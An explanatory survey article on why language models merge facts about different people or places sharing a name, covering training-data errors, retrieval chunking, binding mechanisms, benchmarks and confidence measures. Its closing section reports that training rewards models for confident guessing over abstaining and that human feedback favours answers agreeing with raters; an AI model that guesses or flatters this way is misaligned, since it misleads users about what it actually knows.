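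The publisher Elsevier at first defended the wording in one of its journals as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

The phrase may instead have come from a typing error in Farsi, a possibility Retraction Watch raised in March in *Seven years after ‘noncompliance’ finding, whistleblowers push for retractions* (2025). Most of the papers had authors from Iran. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, explain that the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. They found the phrase in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019.

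The dates suggest that the phrase in those two papers came from translation, since both came out before GPT-3, the first model known to produce it. According to Retraction Watch, the publisher MDPI later changed "vegetative" in one article to "scanning", the word a translator would have meant, which also suggests a translation error. But the column-scanning error also occurred, and Snoswell and colleagues conclude that two unrelated errors produced the same phrase.

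They also tested which models had learned the nonsense phrase by entering passages from the 1950s papers and checking whether each model continued with the phrase or with something sensible. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. In one version of GPT-3.5, completions with the phrase were 2.2 times as probable as the next alternative.

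The team inferred from differences between the models' training data that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* adds that the team could infer this only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl among GPT-3's sources. The prompts came from the papers with the merged columns, so the test shows that the models had learned the phrase, but not how readily they would write it in an ordinary description of a microscope.

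A model that repeats "vegetative electron microscopy" is copying an error in its source, so the model itself hasn't made a false merge. The case still matters for false merges about people, because software can read across columns in any kind of document. It could join two neighbouring entries in a biographical dictionary and produce an ordinary sentence about a judge who studied glaciers. People noticed "vegetative electron microscopy" because it is nonsense, but a search for odd phrases would not find the sentence about the judge. The number of such sentences in the training text is unknown.

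### Context lost in preparation

Developers train models on sequences of a fixed length, often thousands of tokens. Most documents are shorter, so developers pack several into one sequence with a marker between them. Unless developers prevent it, the attention heads can draw on an earlier document while the model predicts the next token of a later one. For example, a court report from Graz might follow an article about ice cores from Svalbard, and the model would learn to predict details of the judge's career with the article still in its context.

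Packing documents into one training sequence probably teaches few specific merges. Developers normally shuffle the documents, so the same two rarely appear together twice, and a chance pairing gives the model little reason to connect them. Packing probably just adds noise, which fits the results of blocking attention between documents. In 2024, Yu Zhao and colleagues found that models trained with this block predicted text better and did better on later tasks than models trained with ordinary packing. Meta used the same block for its Llama 3 models and reported that it made little difference in standard training but was important for very long sequences.

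Zhao and colleagues also tried packing similar documents together, which improved knowledge recall by 9.8%. Searching for similar documents is likely to put pages about two people named Anna Brandt side by side, where the model might learn to distinguish them or might mix them up. Neither team counted false merges.

Dates are another kind of context that is easily lost. A web page may have no date, or may show it in a header that the developers' software discards. The training text then contains "the company's chief executive is" followed by several different names, each correct when it was written. As with the two Anna Brandts, the name that appears in the most sentences gets the highest probability, even if many of those sentences are copies of one report.

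Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, deliberately put conflicts of this form into training text. They invented 1,000 people with two biographies each, identical except for the university or the employer, and another 1,000 with only one biography. They trained four existing models further on this text. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on the same text with the conflicting biographies removed.

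At each layer, the researchers measured the model's most likely answer and its uncertainty. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, uncertainty fell in both copies together until layer 40. After that, it fell almost to zero in the copy without conflicts and rose towards 1 in the other. If the unit is bits, an even split between two answers gives a value of 1. The other three models showed the same pattern. The conflict appeared only in the last layers, which suggests that the models had kept both answers rather than blending them into one.

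Pham and colleagues also replaced the output of single attention layers in the conflicted model with output from the clean copy. In GPT-2 XL, the most effective replacement changed the answer in 21% of cases for the invented people, but replacing the same layer's output changed it in only 9% of cases for real-world facts. Results from invented biographies may therefore transfer poorly to facts models learn from ordinary text.

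This experiment is also the closest to a test with namesakes, because one name has two biographies. But the biographies agree on almost everything, so they describe one person with a contradictory record, whereas two real namesakes would differ in birthplace, profession and most other respects. The test also covered only a single attribute, so it could not reveal a false merge, which becomes apparent only when an answer combines attributes from both biographies.

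If lost context causes merges, restoring it should reduce them. In 2025, Tianyu Gao and colleagues restored some context by putting each document's web address before its text for most of the training, then leaving it out at the end. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 33% less data did as well on general tests as one trained normally on the full data. An address could help to separate the judge on a court's website from the glaciologist on a polar institute's, but it wouldn't help with two people who both have pages on Wikipedia.

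In 2024, Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues went further and gave each training document its own identifier. They first trained a model to associate the identifier with the document's contents, then to cite it when answering a question. This worked on invented biographies with little loss in the model's ability to predict text, as long as the training data included varied versions of the documents. Such a model could in principle cite one document for the judge's appointment and another for the ice cores, which would give a reader a reason to check whether both facts are about the same person. The researchers measured whether the citations were correct, but did not test whether a model trained this way joins two people less often.

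## Why do models merge namesakes when the documents are in front of them?

In the Munich case, Google's system attached a warning to the wrong firm even though it had retrieved the article that the warning came from. Models also make this error in tests that supply the documents, often enough for its frequency to be measured. Experiments on models' internal calculations suggest that this happens partly because a model has to work out which details belong to which name afresh for every prompt, and its ways of doing this become less reliable as the prompt fills up.

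### Counting merged answers

Lee and colleagues built AmbigDocs from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that one name could refer to. The page for "Judge Day", for instance, lists Charles Bernard Day, Edward William Day and William Louis Day. The researchers cut the listed articles into 100-word passages and looked for two passages about different entities that shared a run of four to nine words. They excluded longer runs because those passages were usually almost identical. GPT-4 then wrote a question that the two passages answered differently, such as which state Judge Day was born in. After 1,500 questions, the researchers trained a smaller model to write the rest. They also searched the remaining articles for further answers. This gave 36,098 questions with about three correct answers each. The researchers checked 100 examples by hand and found faults in six.

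Each model received up to five passages about the namesakes, in random order and with the article's title in front of each. A program then sorted the answers into five categories:

- **Complete:** every answer in the passages, each with the entity it belongs to.
- **Partial:** some of the answers, each with its entity.
- **Ambiguous:** one answer, with no indication of whose it is.
- **Merged:** several answers, at least one of them without its entity.
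- **No answer.**

The table gives the percentage of answers in each category when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | Merged | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.9 | 32.1 | 15.2 | 21.0 | 4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.8 | 41.9 | 4.4 | 18.9 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.9 | 33.7 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0 | 47.4 | 18.9 | 20.2 | 6.5 |
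| GPT-4 | 38.9 | 25.0 | 12.0 | 21.0 | 3.1 |

The models differed widely in how often they gave a complete answer, but each merged namesakes in about one answer in five. For example, Llama 2 7B wrote that Senator Grundy served from December 1929 to December 1930 "and again" from October 1829 to July 1838. It had combined Joseph R. Grundy's term with one that Felix Grundy served a century earlier.

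Poor reading doesn't explain these results. On a measure that rewards the right answer together with the right entity, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.84 when given a single passage, but between 0.23 and 0.47 when given all the passages. Invention explains little either, since at least 84% of the words in the answers came from the passages.

The sorting program only checks whether each entity and its answer both occur somewhere in the text, so it would classify an answer as complete even if the model gave Felix's dates to Joseph and Joseph's to Felix. Lee and colleagues saw no such swap in the 600 outputs they inspected.

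In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) tested eleven models on WhoQA, a set of 5,152 questions about properties that several namesakes have. Each question has two to eight correct answers. For "What is George Washington's occupation?", the supplied passages describe the president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. When given one passage at a time, the models answered between 92% and 98% of the questions correctly. When the passages about all the namesakes were in one prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 36.0% and Qwen1.5 14B's from 95.5% to 9.9%, while Llama 3 70B's fell only to 83.8%.

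These figures don't measure how often models merged namesakes, though. An answer counted as correct if it contained all the right occupations, so a sentence describing one George Washington as president, inventor and trombonist would have passed. Many of the failures were also omissions rather than merges. Qwen1.5 72B, for example, often gave the answer for one man and ignored the others.

### Results for newer models

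All of these models are now old. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder with RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions drawn from AmbigDocs. Each question has one to three correct answers, each supported by one to three documents. The researchers added up to two documents in which they had replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and up to two irrelevant documents. A response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and none of the planted wrong ones.

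A page about a namesake is hard to tell from a page with a planted error, because both disagree with the other documents. The model should report the information about the namesake and reject the error. With all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B did this on 32.6% of questions, GPT-4o-mini on 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B on 20.6%.

In a separate test without planted errors, Wang and colleagues supported one of two correct answers with a single document and the other with one to three. As the imbalance grew, scores fell by up to 8%, because the models increasingly dropped the answer with less support. Models learn common facts at the expense of rare ones in training, and something similar evidently happens when they read a prompt.

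RAMDocs scores need some caution. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the published order puts a correct document first in 476 of the 500 cases, which would help a model that simply favours the first document.

Leading 2026 models do very well when asked directly whether two descriptions fit the same person. In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested this on the names of people from the Mongol empire, which vary between languages and often recur within families. Given 108 pairs of names, each with evidence from historical sources, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash judged every pair correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol each declined to decide one pair and got the rest right, so none of the four made a false merge. The small open model Qwen3-8B made 13 errors, all of them false merges.

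*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found much the same with scientists. The models had to choose which of two named people fitted a description. When they were given only the names, their error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. When the prompt included a profile of each scientist, Claude, Gemini and GPT made almost no errors, and DeepSeek's error rate was 3.4%.

Both tests are easier than ordinary use in one respect, because the prompt raises the question of which person is meant. Someone who asks how old the Griswold House is doesn't warn the model that there are two. Neither test counts merged answers as AmbigDocs did, so we can't tell from them how far that one-in-five rate has fallen.

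Models also struggle to separate namesakes in large collections. *Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation* (2026) tested how well leading models could separate an author's own papers from papers by someone else, using about 5,000 papers listed under 50 authors. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 76.

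### How a model keeps details attached to names

Researchers call the connection between an entity and its details in a prompt "binding". Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied binding with short lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". They found that models look up an answer in three ways: by the position of the pair in the list, by the word in the question, and by a direct pointer to the answer word.

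To tell these apart, they ran a model on two texts. The first was the list above with a question about what Tim loves, to which the right answer was "tea". The second read "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asked about Ann, so the right answer was "pie". They took the vector at the last token of the second text, from a layer just before the model fetches its answer, and put it in the same place while the model processed the first text. The model's answer to the first text then depends on what information the vector carried.

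| Method of look-up | What the copied vector carries | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The second pair | jam |
| Word | The pair that contains "Ann" | ale |
| Direct pointer | A link to the word "pie" | pie |

All three methods appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. To check whether the pointer vector held the answer "pie" itself, the researchers changed Ann's choice in the second text to "cod", which did not occur in the first. The model then did not answer "cod", which means that the vector had carried a link to a word that was missing from the first text. When the researchers copied the vector one layer later, after the model had fetched the answer, the model did answer "cod".

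With 20 groups in the list, position determined the answer at the beginning and the end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. When none of the three methods predicted the answer, the model tended to pick an answer from a nearby group. The word and pointer methods make up for much of the loss in the middle, but the word method weakened when Gur-Arieh and colleagues added 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups. The filler also nearly eliminated the position signal in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

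Every person in these lists had a different name. If two women were called Anna Brandt, "the pair that contains Anna Brandt" would fit both pairs, so the word method could not distinguish them unless the question included another detail, such as "glaciologist". The model would have to rely more on position, which is weakest in the middle of a long prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from their account and would help explain why namesakes cause so much more trouble than a single passage does.

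Work from 2026 supports parts of this account and adds to it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also found separate signals for order and for words in the vectors that attention heads compare. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes something like an internal grid, where an entity and a relation together select a cell, which determines the attribute the model predicts. If that is right, whether a model merges two namesakes depends largely on whether they share a row of the grid.

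A model can also have the right information without using it. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of several characters, one after another. The vectors at a character's tokens let them read both that character's trait and the previous character's. But when the model had to name the tall character, it used only the vectors at that character's own tokens. Altering the copy stored with the next character had no effect.

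Open models often make mistakes when a sentence forces two bindings onto one word. Bogdan and Lindsey's example is "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Asked what Bob prepares, Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and much larger open models were often wrong. Most of the models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded on the compressed version too, so the newest models seem able to get around the limit.

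In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) measured how often a model that answers wrongly still holds the correct binding. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, then added 64 random tokens and a question about one noun. When a small open model gave the wrong action word, a simple classifier could still read the right one from the model's internal state about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Pushing the internal state towards the classifier's reading raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models. However, it also made 3% to 36% of previously correct answers wrong, and it requires access to the model's weights, which users of most commercial systems do not have.

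### Two Griswold Houses

The way a system prepares documents can remove the words needed to link each fact to the right namesake. Two passages that Lee and colleagues used in a prompt illustrate this. One comes from Wikipedia's article on the Griswold House in Guilford, Connecticut, and the other from its article on the John N. A. Griswold House in Newport, Rhode Island. A user might ask how old the Griswold House is.

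**Retrieval.** The question does not mention a town, so a search for the name can return both articles.

The system cuts the articles into 100-word passages, even mid-sentence. The Guilford passage starts in the middle of a sentence, gives the house's address, describes its gabled roof and large central chimney, and dates it to around 1764. The Newport passage gives the address, 76 Bellevue Avenue, and the date, 1864, but ends just as it begins to describe the building. Both contain the words "is a 2-1/2 story wood frame structure".

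The titles and addresses make the passages easy to tell apart. If the system had dropped the title and cut the Guilford article one sentence later, after the address, the passage would begin "It is a 2-1/2 story wood frame structure" and go on to the chimney and the date, without naming the house or the town. A search for the exact name would miss it, but a search by meaning could still return it because it describes the age of an old house.

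**Writing.** The prompt now has a passage that ends with a Griswold House, "a 2-1/2 story wood frame structure", and another that starts with almost the same words, so the second reads like a continuation of the first. A model could easily write that the Griswold House at 76 Bellevue Avenue in Newport has a large central chimney and dates from around 1764. Each half of that sentence comes from a passage in the prompt. A reader who noticed 1864 in the Newport passage might well take it for a misprint, because the two dates differ by a single digit.

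The user's question can lose its subject in the same way. *BayesRAG* (2026) points out that "What year is the report for?" fits several documents in a collection once the question no longer identifies the report.

### Fixes and what they cost

Keeping the title with every passage is the easiest fix, and it would very likely have prevented the error about the Griswold House. But it isn't enough, since every AmbigDocs passage had its title and the models still merged namesakes in a fifth of their answers. Lee and colleagues didn't test the same passages without titles, so their results don't show how much the titles helped.

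Chen and Zhang measured the effect of identifying details in a test that included five pairs of different people whose names were spelled identically. With the names alone, five models made 25 decisions and got none right. With dates, family relations and offices from the sources, they got 24 right and abstained once. However, the name itself can cause false merges. Qwen3-8B correctly separated ten pairs when it saw only the descriptions, then merged all ten when the researchers put the names back.

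Another approach is to have the model list all the namesakes. Lee and colleagues put two worked examples of complete answers in the prompt, which raised GPT-4's share of complete answers from 38.9% to 58.6% and cut its share of merged answers from 21.0% to 12.8%. The other four models merged namesakes almost as often as before. In WhoQA, a warning about conflicting passages and some examples raised Qwen1.5 72B's score from 28.2% to 66.8%. Llama 3 8B, which already tended to list everything, did not improve.

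A system can also keep the documents separate until the last step. Wang and colleagues gave each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answered from that document alone. Another call to the model combined the answers, and the agents could then revise theirs, for up to three rounds. The table compares this method on AmbigDocs with a single prompt and with Astute RAG, an older method that groups documents by whether they agree and answers from the most reliable group. The figures are the percentages of questions for which the system gave every right answer and no wrong one.

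| Model | One prompt | Groups by agreement | One agent per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2 | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.2 | 39.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5 | 15.0 | 63.0 |

Grouping documents by agreement did worse than not grouping them, because documents about two namesakes disagree and the method keeps only one side. Documents have to be grouped by entity. Using separate agents helped every model, but five documents can require up to 18 model calls instead of one. The scoring also doesn't check that each answer is given under the right name, so some of the gain could come from answers that still merge namesakes.

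Grouping documents by entity is record linkage with a model making the decisions, and the model can wrongly merge two entities or wrongly split one. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) prompted GPT-5 Nano to look for contradictions between two records and to treat them as the same entity if it found none. This scored 94.95% on F1, a measure that penalizes both false and missed matches. The rule suits detailed records, but if the records for two namesakes are only a line or two long, they will rarely contradict each other, so the rule would merge them.

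*Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026), a study of French company records, reports that a model accepts further records more readily as an entity's profile grows. One wrong page in a group could therefore lead the model to accept others. Asking a second model is a weak safeguard. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), two Claude models agreed on only 42% of 372 borderline pairs of authors. Both were confident that seven pairs were the same person, but one pair was actually two researchers named Kim who had different given names and had worked with the same people.

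Finally, the system can ask the user which person is meant. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that collects an expert's published work, first runs one web search and one model call to check whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the right person, or the tool stops if no user is present. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) proposes a rule for when an agent should ask. The agent scores every plausible candidate and proceeds only if the best score is high enough and far enough ahead of the next. If a request mentions "Alex" and two contacts score 0.81 and 0.78, the higher score might pass the threshold, but the gap is too small for the agent to proceed.

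Stricter rules lead to more questions to the user and more false splits. Pham, Ngo and colleagues give the example of one document that calls George Washington a farmer and another that calls him the first president. A cautious system could list two people, although both documents are about the same man. For each model, they also reviewed up to 100 questions on which it had missed every answer. GPT-3.5 had declined to answer in 99% of its cases, often by asking which person the user meant. The user then had to read all the passages to reply.

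Chen and Zhang's results show that a cautious model can miss many true matches when evidence is thin. Given only names, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to decide 96% of 316 pairs. It made no errors on the rest, but it joined at most 13 of the 158 pairs that referred to the same person. Given source evidence, it decided all but one of 108 pairs and correctly joined all 54 that belonged together. The extra detail let it join the pairs it had missed without making any false merges, whereas a looser threshold would normally reduce missed matches but increase false merges.

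## Why does a merged answer sound certain?

A merged answer can sound completely certain, as the Munich overview did when it opened with "Ja". This is possibly because a model's confidence reflects how well its information supports a claim, not how likely that information is to be about the right person.

### The missing factor

Suppose a user asks where Anna Brandt studied, and the model has information that an Anna Brandt studied in Vienna. The link is right if that information is about the woman the user means. The probability that the answer is true is then

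P(claim true) = P(link right) × P(true given link right) + P(link wrong) × P(true given link wrong).

Say the link is right with probability 0.7. The information is reliable, so if the link is right, the answer is true with probability 0.95. If the link is wrong, the answer could still be true by luck, because both women might have studied in Vienna. Put that at 0.05. The result is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.665 + 0.015 = 0.68.

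The answer is false about one time in three, yet it reads as 95% certain.

More sources of the same kind hardly help. If further pages about the same Anna Brandt raise the 0.95 to 0.99, the total rises only to 0.71. Evidence about which woman the user means helps much more. With a link probability of 0.9, the total is 0.86.

A wrong link also makes many statements false at once. If ten statements like this one depend on the same link, 6.8 of them will be true on average, but few answers will be close to that average, because nearly all ten will be true in 70% of cases and nearly all will be false in the other 30%.

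Ordinary tests of calibration, which compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, could easily miss the problem. If only one question in twenty has such a doubtful link, a model that always states 95% confidence will be right about 94% of the time and so appear well calibrated.

The formula follows from the rules of probability, but the claim that a model's confidence leaves out the link needs evidence. Whether that claim holds may depend on how one measures confidence. Wording is a poor measure. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 15.22% of the GPT-4o answers that expressed strong certainty were wrong, and Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate however certain they sounded. A merged answer may therefore sound certain partly because of the model's style.

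Asking a model to state its confidence as a number works somewhat better. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) checked 100 claims from generated biographies. The average stated confidence was 0.919 for the 83 claims that the evidence supported and 0.830 for the five that it contradicted. One of those five had a confidence of at least 0.90. Five false claims are too few for a reliable estimate, and the study did not check whether any of them came from facts about another person with the same name.

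### Familiar names

Evidence from inside models suggests that a familiar name makes them more likely to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal vectors into components called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or property.

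Some features were active almost only at the end of known names, and others almost only at the end of unknown ones. Adding a single letter to a known name could activate an unknown-name feature, as with "Michael Joordan".

The researchers artificially strengthened these features to test whether they affect behaviour. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature had a weaker effect overall, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. The unknown-name feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which interferes with how the model extracts facts from it.

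*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default whenever a user asks something. A familiar name activates other features that suppress this group. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model answered that it had no record of him. When the researchers activated the known-name features, it named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the corresponding features for Michael Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified".

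One of the study's examples looks like a merged reference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. It refused when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. For Karpathy, some of the known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. Recognising his name had apparently been enough to prevent a refusal, although the model could not name one of his papers.

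The mechanism explains only part of why a merged answer sounds certain. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features far beyond their normal strength, and activating the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

Neither team tested namesakes. Both compared familiar names with unfamiliar ones, but a name shared by two people may be familiar because of only one of them. If the judge were famous, "Anna Brandt" would probably activate the known-name features in a question about the glaciologist too, and the model would answer when it should have refused or asked. But the features might also respond to context, since models can distinguish well-known entities with the same name once they have processed enough of the sentence. To find out, researchers could put a description of a famous person's obscure namesake before the name and check whether the known-name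 features weaken. If they stay strong, they are responding to the name rather than the person.

### The same wrong answer every time

Another measure of confidence is whether a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They then computed the entropy of the groups,

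H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of group k. If all ten answers to "Where was Anna Brandt born?" are "Graz", H is 0. If eight are "Graz" and two "Tromsø", it is about 0.5 (with natural logarithms), and if all ten differ, it is 2.3.

Semantic entropy predicted errors better than the older methods in the comparison. It averaged 79.0 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, while entropy computed on the exact wording scored 69.1. On this scale, 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation of right and wrong answers.

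This measure can miss a merge completely. If a model gives the judge's birthplace every time a user asks for the glaciologist's, H is 0, as it is for a fact the model has learned perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for errors that change from one sample to the next, and wrote that it does not suit "consistent errors learned from the training data". Farquhar repeated the warning in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024) and added that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

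The version of the entropy method for longer texts has the same weakness. It splits a biography into single claims, writes questions that each claim would answer and samples new answers. In the biography of Dick Hanley that combined two men, the model might give the swimmer's year of birth every time and the football figure's year of death every time, so both claims would have an entropy of zero.

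*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such cases self-consistent errors, which it defines as wrong answers whose meaning stays the same in 15 further samples. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) instead rewords the question, and separates errors that persist under every wording from those that at least one wording corrects. It calls the persistent errors "confabulations", nearly the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word. The rewordings may not add hints, so "What is Anna Brandt's birthplace?" would be allowed but "Where was the glaciologist Anna Brandt born?" would not. A merge would therefore still count as persistent even if adding one word, such as "glaciologist", could correct it.

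### How common are high-certainty errors?

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured how certain models are when they make one kind of error. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly every time in several attempts, then asked them again after a distracting introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project. The model now answered some of them wrongly. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

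Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold. About 20% of wrong answers had a probability of 0.5 or more in the base version of Mistral 7B, and 0.9 or more in the version trained to follow instructions. Gemma 2 27B gave its wrong answers with at least as much certainty as the smaller 9B version.

Simhi and colleagues compared Mistral's high-certainty errors on one set of questions under two different introductions. The errors overlapped by 28%, against 5% for randomly chosen errors, so they were not just random lapses. They also tested methods that use uncertainty to decide which answers to withhold. Checking whether repeated samples agreed let through more of the errors than the other methods did.

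The 10–40% range is not an estimate for false merges. The study deliberately left out cases where the model is certain of a wrong answer because it learned that answer as correct, and a merge fixed in the weights would be such a case. The sample might include merges in which a common fact displaced a rare one that the model had also learned, but the researchers did not sort the errors by cause. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) covers wrong answers held with unusually high confidence more generally, and describes them as persisting even when the model is given evidence against them. If false merges also persist, showing the model the right person's page would not be enough to correct them.

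### Questions that could mean several things

The closest current test of the missing factor is *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which compares models' uncertainty on clear and ambiguous versions of the same questions. The researchers ran 16 measures of uncertainty on five models, using 539 sets of three questions they had written. Each set has one question with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one that nobody could answer without asking for clarification, such as "When was that building constructed?"

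The models almost never asked what the user meant. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.5% of cases, Qwen2.5 14B in 0.7%, and the other three, including GPT-4.1, never did. The prompt told the models to provide only the answer, in one sentence and without explanations, so they would probably ask more often in ordinary use.

Uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for clear questions that the models got wrong, because a model tended to settle on one interpretation and keep to it. We would expect this if the models' confidence did not account for doubt about the link.

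The table shows how well two of the measures identified bad answers, first with clear questions only and then with ambiguous ones mixed in. Any answer to an ambiguous question counted as bad unless the model asked for clarification or declined. A score of 1 means withholding the most uncertain answers first removes the bad ones in the best possible order, and 0 means it does no better than withholding answers at random.

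| Model | Agreement between samples, clear only | Agreement between samples, mixed | Stated confidence, clear only | Stated confidence, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.757 | 0.356 | 0.764 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.468 | 0.291 | 0.855 | 0.305 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.690 | 0.397 | 0.625 | 0.577 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.623 | 0.202 | 0.478 | 0.387 |

Agreement between samples became much less useful for every model. The usefulness of stated confidence collapsed for GPT-4.1 but fell much less for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. The strongest form of the argument is therefore wrong, because some models' estimates of how likely they are to be right reflect part of the doubt, even though their answers don't show it.

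These questions are ambiguous because the researchers removed context, and most people would notice that "that building" is unidentified. "How old is the Griswold House?" looks complete even if more than one building has that name, so the effect could well be stronger with shared names, but the study did not test them.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) supports estimating the two doubts separately. Adding a signal of a question's ambiguity to the usual uncertainty scores improved error prediction for every model, measure and dataset tested. The signal would have added little if the scores had already included that doubt. The method needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear, and the researchers have not yet tried it on answers from retrieved documents.

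*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) warns that rewriting a question before measuring its ambiguity can remove the ambiguity by choosing one reading. For example, a search system that changed "the Griswold House" to "the Griswold House in Newport" would then report high confidence in an answer about a house the user may not have meant.

### Merges that do show up as wavering

Some merges are unstable. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that sometimes correctly names KRAS G12C as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes names KRAS G12D. These are mutations of the same gene, and their names differ by one letter. The researchers did not trace the cause, but confusion between the similar names is plausible, and repeated sampling would reveal it. Uncertainty also rose in the models that Pham, Borkakoty and Hou trained on conflicting biographies.

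Repeated sampling is probably less likely to reveal a merge when one person has much more coverage than the other. If a model answers "Graz" with probability 0.8 and "Tromsø" with probability 0.2, ten independent samples will all agree only about 11% of the time. If the split is 98 to 2, they will all agree about 82% of the time. The model would therefore be most likely to replace the glaciologist's facts with the judge's in the same cases where the samples are least likely to show the error.

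*Why Don't You Know?* reports a result that fits this explanation. When questions had several acceptable answers, larger models looked more uncertain, but for two of the smaller models, some uncertainty measures worked slightly better than on questions with one answer. The researchers suggest that small models may know only one of the answers and repeat it. Similarly, a model that has learned about only one Anna Brandt would have no competing answers to choose between.

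Variation between sampled answers can also be a false alarm, because it occurs even when nothing is wrong. If N answers are equally good and each gets a probability of 1/N, the measured uncertainty rises to log N even though every answer is right. An ordinary user also sees only one sample, which usually sounds as certain as any other.

### Do models simply guess?

A rival explanation, which needs no missing factor, is that training and grading reward models for guessing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Under right-or-wrong marking, an answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A request for clarification also scores zero under such marking, which could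 explain why models seldom ask which Anna Brandt the user means.

Their argument also covers the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, which were guesses that semantic entropy would have caught.

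Some evidence suggests that later training makes confidence less reliable. Before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but afterwards they matched it less closely. Simhi and colleagues' results for Mistral also suggest this effect. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists human feedback as a further cause, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A question about "Anna Brandt" implies that there is only one, and a rater may prefer an answer that accepts this to one that corrects it.

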